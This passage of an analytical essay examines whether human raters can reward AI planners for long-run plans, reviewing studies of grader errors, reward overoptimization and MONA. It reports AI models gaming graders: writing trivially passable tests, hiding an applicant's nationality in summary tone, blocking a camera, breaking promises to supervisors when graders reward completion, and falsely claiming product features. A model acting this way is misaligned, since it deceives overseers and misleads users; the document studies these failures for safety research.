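Developers typically train AI weather models on about 40 years of past weather. The models learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. At six-hour steps, 40 years provide about 58,000 examples, each covering the whole planet. The laws of physics stay the same throughout, and physical models help fill gaps in the observations. Forecasters then find out within days whether the new model is better than the old one.

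Social plans offer none of this. A country has few harbour districts, and each five-year plan takes five years to produce a single, ambiguous result. The rules also change, so a model trained on plans from the 1990s has learned little about cities where many people work from home. Unlike a hurricane forecast, a city's forecast can also affect the outcome. Firms may move to the harbour because the city expects it to grow.

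Even with these advantages, AI has so far extended hurricane forecasts by only a day, and the atmosphere's sensitivity to small errors still limits how far ahead anyone can forecast daily weather.

### Why a better planner may gain little from the distant future

In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied this kind of limit to AI planners. They argued that in a complex world, every forecaster's accuracy declines with the horizon until it is no better than a simple rule's, so a sophisticated forecaster's lead over a simple one must shrink too. Since long-term plans depend on such forecasts, extra intelligence should help less with long-term strategy than with short tasks. People who use AI systems for the short tasks might then be able to compete with an AI system that pursues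 long-term goals.

The vacancy-rate model from earlier shows how this works. Suppose the planner knows the district's present deviation from average exactly, while the judge's information captures only half of its variance. The planner's forecast h years ahead explains a share ρ^(2h) of the variance in outcomes, and the judge's explains half as much. The planner's lead, in percentage points of variance explained, is:

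| Share of deviation kept each year (ρ) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 30 | 18 |

With ρ = 0.8, the planner's better information is almost useless after ten years, but with ρ = 0.95, the planner still has a large lead at five years, when the city wants its jobs. The argument implies that the lead eventually disappears, but only measurements can show whether this happens before a plan's important effects arrive.

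In a chaotic system, greatly reducing the initial errors extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every three days, a forecaster whose initial errors are a hundred times smaller can see at most about 20 days further. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think something similar holds for politics. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit set by chance. The tie between bots and professionals in 2026 fits this prediction, but it would also fit if bots were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level. If bots pull far ahead on short-range questions, people are not at the limit on those questions, though they could still be at the limit on ten-year questions.

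### How a planner could gain without long foresight

A planner doesn't need to predict events that it can respond to. Suppose that a boom and a slump are equally likely, and nobody can tell which is coming. The tram would bring 900 jobs in a boom and 100 in a slump, an average of 500. The grants would bring 300 in a boom and 500 in a slump, an average of 400. A planner who waits a year to see which happens, then picks the better option, averages 700 jobs, or 650 if waiting means 50 fewer jobs. Even the lower figure is 150 more than the planner would average by choosing the tram at the start, and it requires no better forecast of the economy. Similarly, a strong chess player can expect to beat a weak one without knowing which moves either of them will make.

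People can also adapt, so adapting gives an AI planner an advantage only if it notices changes sooner or responds better than they do. But such advantages can add up over many short steps. Adapting also makes a written five-year plan a poor guide to what will happen, because the outcome depends on choices the planner has not yet made.

Some resources are useful in almost any future. A city with a cash reserve, spare land and the legal right to change its contracts can cope with a boom or a slump. A planner can collect such resources without knowing which of them it will need. An AI system that pursues goals of its own could do the same, since money, computing power and people's trust would help with most goals. Barak and Edelman's argument is less reassuring about such a system, because gaining influence within the next month takes only short-range foresight, and the influence can last.

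Finally, some distant effects may be predictable only to the planner. An AI system that has read every lease in the district might know that the district's largest employer can leave in year four. If the system will also manage the project, it may be able to predict its own later decisions, which the official can't. It can also make the future more predictable by controlling it. For example, an early contract that is very expensive to cancel makes it likely that the tram will still run in 20 years, even if forecasts of the city's economy are worthless that far ahead. The official could learn about the leases and the contract by asking the right questions, so the planner's advantage there would come from having read more.

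### Measuring the gap between planner and judge

The tournaments compare AI systems with people at forecasting events that neither controls. Their results don't show whether an AI system understands the effects of its own plan better than the person rating it. To find out, researchers would need to ask both to forecast those effects at several horizons before anyone acts on the plan, and then measure the effects.

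The formula from Tiwari and colleagues could measure how much a planner's forecasts would add to a judge's. If g is the judge's forecast of an effect, f the planner's and y the measured effect, then M²/A is how much the judge's mean squared error would fall if the judge made the best use of the planner's forecast. If that reduction were close to zero at five years, the planner's stated forecasts would contain almost nothing useful that the judge's lack. The planner might still be able to predict things that the judge can't, but not report them.

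Games can provide such data where real cities can't. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building a civilisation, to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one move, and play on many times with and without the change. The average difference after 10, 50 or 200 turns is the move's true effect.

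Researchers could use the same set-up to distinguish between explanations for an AI planner's success by letting the planner make one move and then handing the game to another player. If the benefit disappears, it depended on the planner's later moves. If it remains, and the planner had predicted it while the judge had not, the planner saw further. If it remains but neither predicted it, the move may have created options that proved useful later. Freeciv's rules never change and the planner can play thousands of practice games, so it could see much further there than in a real city.

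## What weak long-run prediction does to a reward

If nobody can predict a plan's distant effects well, a reward based on such predictions is unlikely to be much good either. The worry about training AI systems to make long-run plans rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Training on human feedback works because people can check work more easily than they can produce it.
2. Checking a long-run plan means forecasting its effects.
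3. Forecasts of long-run effects are weak.
4. The reward therefore contains little information about the effects that matter most.

Each step is partly true, but the argument omits the distinction between random errors in the ratings and errors that follow a pattern. An AI system learns very different things from each.

### Whether a plan is easier to check than to write

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defended OpenAI's plan to train AI systems on human judgements by arguing that people can judge things they couldn't do themselves. For example, football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Leike also pointed to NeurIPS, an AI conference where a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper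 77% of the time.

Agreement between two committees is weaker evidence than it looks. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Even committees that choose carefully could agree on a paper and both be wrong about whether it will matter in ten years.

In most of Leike's examples, the evaluator can see the result, such as the score or the finished phone. Leike says the principle fails for some products, such as nutritional supplements, because buyers can't tell whether they work. He also leaves open how much easier it is to review code than to write it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run the code. An official judging a five-year plan has much the same problem, because the only way to test the plan is to carry it out.

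Leike proposed an AI system that helps with alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). He thought people could supervise it without using long-term outcomes, and he expected this to be easier than aligning an agent that acts in the world like a chief executive. He did not claim that people can easily check long-run plans, so if they turn out to be bad at checking five-year plans, that limits how far anyone can extend his proposal but doesn't refute it.

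Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging whether a situation would be good is much easier than finding a way to bring it about. That claim is about judging outcomes. Any official can say that 11,500 jobs are better than 11,200, but it is hard to know which plan leads to which number, and being sure of one's values doesn't help.

### Picking the best of a hundred plans

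We can use the predictive correlation r, the correlation between the predicted and actual values of a set of plans, to calculate how much value is lost by choosing plans with a weak forecast. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 plans and the official picks the one with the highest rating. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Each rating is the plan's true value plus random noise, which also follows a bell curve.

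The ratings then have an SD of 1/r. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 SDs above the mean, so the winning rating averages 2.5/r. By the shrinkage rule from the randomised trials, the true value to expect is r² times the rating:

r² × 2.5/r = 2.5r

| Predictive correlation (r) | Chance of picking the better of two plans | True value of the best-rated of 100 | Its rating |
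|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.45 | 65% | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 2.3 | 2.8 |

A rating with an r of 0.2 is still worth having, since picking the top-rated of 100 plans gains half an SD over picking one at random. An official with an r of 0.8 would gain almost as much by choosing between just two plans. Drafting more plans is a poor substitute for better ratings. At an r of 0.2, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the gain only from 0.5 to 0.65 SD.

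A rating of a long-run plan is also not entirely a long-run forecast. Suppose half the variance in the plans' value comes from things the official can mostly check today, such as costs, with an r of 0.9. The other half comes from unrelated distant effects, with an r of 0.2. If the official weights the two parts as well as possible, the overall r is

√(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.65

The best-rated of 100 plans is then 1.6 SDs better than average, but about 95% of that gain comes from the half that the official can check. The reward is fairly strong overall, but it does almost nothing to improve the distant effects.

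### How accurate the ratings might be

The chance of picking the better of two plans comes from the formula

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the official draws two plans at random, the difference between their ratings and the difference between their true values also have a correlation of r. The formula gives the probability that two bell-curve quantities with that correlation have the same sign.

The same formula, run backwards, converts the 65% success rate of Otis's individual experts into an r of about 0.45, and the 86% success rate of groups of 30 into about 0.9. This assumes that forecasts and results follow bell curves, that all forecasts are equally noisy, and that pairs are drawn at random. It also treats each trial's measured result as the truth, so the experts' real r was probably somewhat higher.

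GPT-6 Astra's error on Vivalt's trials was 55% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect. If its forecasts were well calibrated, r would be about 0.74. But those trials covered many subjects, and it may be easier to tell a strong treatment in one field from a weak one in another than to rank rival plans for one harbour.

None of these figures is for five-year plans, so the r of 0.2 for a plan's distant effects is only an illustration. The actual correlation could be 0.1 or 0.6.

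### A winner that disappoints

With an r of 0.2, an official who takes the ratings at face value expects the winning plan to be 12.5 SDs better than average, but it turns out to be 0.5 SDs better. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that such disappointment is normal even if no estimate is biased, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated.

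The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options whose estimates have a typical error of 1. If the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

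If all the ratings are equally noisy, the curse doesn't change which plan ranks first. The official then errs only in judging whether that plan is worth its cost.

Weak prediction does more damage when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose 50 plans bring their benefits early, with an r of 0.8, and 50 bring them late, with an r of 0.2. The true values are equally spread out in both groups. The top-rated early plan has an average rating of 2.8 and the top-rated late plan 11.2, so the official almost always picks a late plan. The top-rated late plan has an average true value of 0.45, compared with 1.8 for the top-rated early plan. With unshrunk ratings, the official therefore tends to pick the plans that are hardest to judge, even without any bias towards them.

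### Errors that average out

Unlike a single choice, training draws on thousands of judgements. If ratings have a correlation of r with the plans' true values, the variance of their noise is 1/r² − 1 times the variance of those values, which is 24 times when r is 0.2 and about 0.56 times when r is 0.8. Averaging k independent ratings divides the noise variance by k, so the average of about 43 ratings with an r of 0.2 is as accurate as one rating with an r of 0.8. Weak ratings with independent errors make training slower and more expensive, but they still favour better plans on average.

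Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with a grader that makes mistakes. In their model, the result depends on

J = share of good answers approved − share of bad answers approved

If J is above zero, training eventually leads to good answers, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. An evaluator who approves 55% of good plans and 45% of bad ones has a J of 0.1, which would be enough for the model to improve. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the grades.

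Reward models can also tolerate a lot of noise in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted 25% of a reward model's training labels, and the model still picked the better answer 80% of the time. With 50% of the labels corrupted, it picked the better answer 76% of the time. With entirely random labels, it did so 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The harm may still be large in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that noise levels of 20–30% measurably reduced performance, with no safe threshold. This can be consistent with Rad and colleagues' result, which describes where training ends up if it goes on long enough, because real training runs stop earlier.

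The errors also have to be independent. If officials with an r of 0.2 share just 10% of their noise variance, perhaps because they all read the same optimistic report on trams, then averaging any number of their ratings can't raise r above 0.54. Otis's experts seem to have shared much less of their error, since groups of 30 reached an r of about 0.9.

### Errors that training learns

A shared error can be worse than a limit on accuracy, because a reward model may learn it. Suppose officials rating tram plans underestimate maintenance costs, so they rate plans without a maintenance budget 2 points higher on average, although those plans are worse. Individual ratings also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 50 ratings of each kind of plan, the 2-point difference is no larger than its standard error, so a reward model could easily miss it. With 5,000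 of each, the difference is ten times its standard error. The extra data averages out the random noise but not the shared error, so the reward model can learn to score plans lower for including a maintenance budget.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters whose circumstances push their judgements in the same direction, and warns that a larger dataset doesn't reliably remove the resulting bias.

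Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic grading errors. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a grader whose mistakes they controlled. When the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejected 50% of correct ones, training slowed but ended at about the same accuracy. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual.

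Accepting wrong answers that shared some feature did lasting harm. One grader accepted answers that were nearly right. After about 50 steps, it accepted almost all of the models' wrong answers, and the models stopped improving. Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to begin answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but their accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write what looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

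Egashira and colleagues could not predict these outcomes from the grader's initial error rate. A grader that made very few mistakes at first could still ruin the training, because the models learned to produce the answers it misgraded. Similarly, an r measured on plans written by people may not hold for plans by an AI system that has trained on the evaluator's ratings. A feature that fools the evaluator will hardly affect the measured r if it is rare in ordinary plans.

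Leike acknowledged part of this problem, noting that people may find work designed to mislead them much harder to evaluate. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that training AI systems to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer relies too heavily on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to improve a language model's answers, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. The true score rose at first and then fell. For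 the best of n answers, it followed the curve

d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues point out that bell-curve noise alone can't explain the fall, because by the shrinkage rule a higher rating would always mean a higher expected true value. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers are better within the usual range, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond that range.

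Rare but huge random errors can also make the true score fall. Suppose an official's ratings have an r of 0.8, but one in 100 is enormously inflated at random. Among 100 plans, there is a 63% chance of at least one such rating, in which case the official effectively picks a plan at random. The average gain drops from 2.0 SDs to about 0.7, and with 1,000 plans it almost disappears. Only systematic errors, which depend on the plans, can make the choice worse than a random one.

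The experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so it left out the problem that matters most for five-year plans, which is that the judge can be wrong. More comparisons improved the results, but those comparisons were all correct by definition.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

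√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model from its starting point (the same quantity as d² above). The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like picking the highest of many draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. That supports using the best-of-100 calculation as a rough guide to training as well as selection.

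Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the achievable gain only slowly. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

In theory, a flawed reward could become more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective about outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, while a less capable agent can do well. However, the capable agent in the proof knows how its environment works. A planner with poor long-range foresight would find it harder to reach extreme outcomes on purpose.

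### Models that side with the grader

A planner can get a high rating by predicting the official's reaction instead of the city's future. That reaction comes soon after the plan is finished, and training gives the planner thousands of chances to practise predicting it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more responsive to what they think their grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

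In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The share of runs in which it broke the promise was:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest otherwise. An evaluator who saw only the 9% might have concluded that training made the model more trustworthy.

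Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, later versions followed the grader's more often. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party.

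These results come from versions of one model without safety training, mostly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, none of which involved a long-run plan. But their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that a model that follows an imperfect grader can pursue what looks correct instead of what is correct. With a harbour plan, the difference might not show for five years. A planning model with this tendency might leave out maintenance costs because officials like cheap plans, even if it could predict that the tram would break down.

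### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how such errors could affect a whole society. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because they soon see whether it worked, but they can't learn in the same way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better. Christiano expects machine learning to help with both kinds of goal, but much more with the ones people can measure quickly. Police forces might improve more at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and companies more at raising profits than at serving customers.

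This can happen even if the measurements are accurate. Suppose plans that create more jobs in the first year tend to leave fewer in the fifth, with a correlation of −0.5. If an official picks the plan with the most first-year jobs out of 100 plans, it will have about 2.5 standard deviations more first-year jobs than the average plan, but about 1.25 fewer standard deviations of fifth-year jobs. If the correlation were positive, the same rule would improve both. So the official has to know whether a short-run measure rises or falls with the long-run result before using it to choose a plan.

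Christiano expects people to notice such problems and improve their measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. Egashira and colleagues' experiment shows such a problem on a small scale, since their models got better at earning approval while getting worse at arithmetic. It doesn't show that people would fail to notice in time. They are more likely to notice too late when a plan's effects are distant, because an official may approve many more plans before the first results arrive.

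### What an evaluator can still do

An evaluator only has to rank the plans, so errors that affect all of them equally don't change the result. An official's errors about two routes for the same tram line are likely to be similar. Comparing a tram with grants is riskier, because the official could be too hopeful about only one of them.

Evaluators could also concentrate on rejecting bad plans. Millidge suggests that an evaluator who is unsure how good something is can assume it is bad. This works better if disasters are easier to recognise than ordinary failures. If they aren't, and r is 0.2, rejecting the lower-rated half of the plans removes only about 70% of the worst 1%. With an r of 0.8, it removes nearly all of them. Some disasters have early signs, such as a loan the city could never repay, and r might be high for those even when the official can't predict jobs.

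This caution would also lead the official to turn down good plans that are merely unusual, and it could teach a planner to sound certain. Millidge himself warns that an AI system may find weaknesses in a reward model if developers optimise directly against it, especially when the system is much more capable than the reward model.

Some long-run effects are predictable, as the nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts and steady population trends show. Parts of a plan can be even more predictable, such as the repayment schedule of a 30-year loan or the permanent loss of a demolished warehouse. When a plan's effects fade quickly, the official loses little by being unable to predict far ahead. The argument that long-run rewards are weak therefore applies only to plans whose important effects are both lasting and hard to predict.

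People already choose between long-run plans without much foresight, as when councils build trams, companies build factories and students choose careers. An official whose forecasts correlate with outcomes at r = 0.2 does only about 0.1 SDs better, on average, when choosing between two plans than if they had tossed a coin, yet cities still function. If an AI system only offered the official the same two plans, little would change.

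But an AI planner can draft thousands of plans, and training can adapt them to the official's tastes. Consultants and lobbyists already tailor proposals to the people who will judge them, and Christiano compares the early stages of the problem to corporate lobbying. An AI planner could get far more practice than any lobbyist. The official's r on ordinary plans therefore matters less than how much of it remains after the planner trains on the official's ratings. Researchers could estimate this by comparing the ratings with measured effects before and after training, but they would have to wait five years to measure the effects of five-year plans.

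## Training methods that depend less on long-run prediction

A developer can't do much to improve an official's foresight, but can change which judgements are used as the reward. The official might approve one step at a time, see simulated consequences before rating a plan, reward early results, or judge the plan in stages. All of these methods still need a forecast, but they differ in how far ahead the forecast extends and whether a planner can gain from its errors.

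### Approving steps instead of results

In 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer who had thought carefully would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions.

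The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose one tram route crosses old dock land, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the ground will give way but expects the official to know whether it will. If the official always rates the best route 1 and the others 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for the dock route and chooses it. If the official would rate a collapse −200 and a safe detour 0.9, the expected rating for the dock route falls to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, and the agent chooses the detour.

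*The spectrum* (2022), written by Stuhlmüller and Byun for the AI research organisation Ought, applies similar thinking to training. Developers usually supervise outcomes, adjusting a system according to how good its results are. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer to supervise the process, judging whether each piece of work is the right thing to do. Engineers similarly trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

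For the harbour, an AI system might look up similar tram lines, check whether studies of them separated the tram's effect from regional growth, and estimate the running costs. The official can rate each piece of work today. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that rating the work this way is useful because it works for long-range tasks that have no outcome data and leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

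Judging each step separately still relies on the forecast that good steps will add up to a good result. Physics gave the telescope's engineers strong reasons to expect that, but an official has no equally reliable account of how a tram brings jobs. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on ratings of individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but says it is unknown how far this extends to other subjects. Raters can check a step in a proof as soon as it is written, but they have to wait to find out whether firms will move to be near the tram.

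Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe a compromise for a system that advises businesses. People approve decisions in advance, and a black-box predictor of long-run results chooses between those that look about equally good. If the official found both harbour plans sound, the predictor would choose between them by making the forecast that the official couldn't make or check.

### How MONA works

Rating each step doesn't prevent long-range scheming if training also credits early steps with later rewards. Suppose a planner first proposes how the city should count jobs and then proposes a plan. It could propose a loose count that includes everyone who works in the district for at least a day, then a plan full of short festivals. The official rates the loose count 0.5 and a strict count 0.6, but the plan that follows is rated 0.9 under the loose count and 0.5 under the strict one. Ordinary reinforcement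 learning compares the totals, which are 1.4 with the loose count and 1.1 with the strict one, so the planner learns to propose the loose count.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In the multi-step form, at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

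immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards

and MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + evaluator's approval

Approval is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The evaluator gives it without seeing what the step leads to, and training never credits a step with rewards that arrive later. In the example, the planner compares only 0.6 with 0.5, so it learns to propose the strict count even if the official doesn't notice the scheme.

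Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation and its current ratings, but nothing after that. Those ratings include the evaluator's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the evaluator about a single step. MONA therefore doesn't prevent the agent from flattering the evaluator or leaving the maintenance costs out of a summary.

### What the MONA tests found

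Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards affect earlier steps.

In a coding task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so it earned high rewards even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

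The second task used invented loan applications, in which an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

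In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Using the team's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

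These tests show that MONA can work, but not how often developers would need it. Farquhar and colleagues designed the settings to provoke cheating, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The team's follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that in an early version of the coding task, the model seldom cheated to begin with and both methods taught it to behave well. In comments on *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a team member wrote that most of the team had moved on to other work and that they hoped others would test the method on more ordinary tasks.

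### Approval is still a forecast

Approving a single step requires a forecast, just as rating a whole plan does, and dividing a plan into steps doesn't necessarily shorten the forecast. An official deciding whether to sign a 20-year tram contract has to look as far ahead as when approving the whole tram plan.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best plan if approval equals the true value of continuing in the best possible way. They also prove that it does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the true value of letting that expert finish the job. Neither result covers an evaluator who is wrong about the future. The official who expects 11,300 jobs with the tram and 11,350 with the grants will approve the grants, and MONA will train the planner to propose them.

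If a city could carry out thousands of harbour plans and measure the results of each after five years, a planner trained on those results could find plans better than anyone had foreseen. It could also find plans that exploit the way the city counts jobs. Training on the official's approval instead makes both less likely, because the planner earns no reward for distant effects that the official doesn't expect.

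The official could use a better forecaster to improve the approval, but this can undo the protection. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by safety. In the safest, evaluators predict how they would finish the task themselves, though this rules out plans they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best choice will often be to predict how useful a step will be if the AI system continues the task. They rank prediction markets, simulations and real outcomes as less safe because these reward a step for consequences the evaluator may not understand.

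They saw this happen in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval, instead of asking a model to rate each summary. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The follow-up post therefore advises against basing approval on a highly accurate prediction of the outcome. For example, if an AI forecaster correctly predicted how many jobs the city would count, its prediction could lead the official to approve the loose count.

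This is awkward because AI forecasts are among the more promising ways to help an official see ahead. The official might avoid part of the problem by asking the AI narrower questions, such as how many passengers the tram will carry, and then deciding for themselves whether the step makes sense. Nobody seems to have tested how much protection this preserves.

In practice, a trained model would often have to replace the evaluator. Heath tried this in the grid game with two simple models, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating, and used the difference as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. The experiment doesn't show whether learned approval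 is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

Some commenters on the team's post worried that a planner would learn to propose steps that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. One of the researchers replied that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu can see the mistake and approve going back. That works when mistakes show up immediately. Another argument from a commenter was that it's easier to fool someone about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. This is plausible for a task the overseer can follow, but a single step, such as signing a contract, can hide as much as a whole plan.

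### What a short horizon gives up

The most serious objection to MONA is that it could rule out valuable long-run plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems in use at the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

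Steven Byrnes expects process-based supervision to greatly reduce the performance of more capable systems. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he describes an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its bolts. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether the question is useful. For the system to choose that question, the auditor would also have to rate it above thousands of similar ones, because the system aims only for the auditor's approval.

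Byrnes thinks that MONA would most affect steps taken to gain information. In an earlier example, choosing the harbour tram at once brought an average of 500 jobs, while waiting a year to see whether the economy boomed or slumped brought 650. But waiting looks like a year without progress. Under MONA, the planner learns to wait only if the official understands why waiting brings more jobs on average, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it could discover the benefit from the results.

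However, ordinary reinforcement learning needs those results. AlphaGo could play millions of games, each with a clear winner, whereas a city gets one ambiguous result every five years. A developer who can't train on real outcomes doesn't lose much by giving them up. Developers therefore probably lose the most by using MONA on long tasks that a computer can repeat quickly and score accurately, such as building software. For harbour plans, the realistic alternative to MONA is another kind of rating.

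Byrnes accepts that the method stops training from directly rewarding attempts to gain power in the real world. But he thinks a capable system trained on a short horizon could still develop long-range goals of its own. Its auditors care about the future, so the system has to think about the future to predict their ratings well, and it might come to care about the future too.

### Showing the evaluator simulated consequences

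Another approach is to use hindsight feedback, a rating the evaluator gives after observing or simulating an action's consequences. Foresight feedback is a rating given before anyone knows them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *RLHS* for chatbots that advise customers. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the evaluator gives a rating after a simulation of what the customer does next and how it turns out.

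In the main experiment, a large language model played a customer who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbots could see which of three products had the feature. The customer talked to two chatbots, chose what to buy and said which chatbot it preferred. In the foresight condition, the customer stated its preference right after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had bought met its needs. With "oracle hindsight", it had the full information.

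Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. One chatbot trained with foresight feedback learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Its satisfaction ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true score fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the true score was 0.18.

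The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Measure | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
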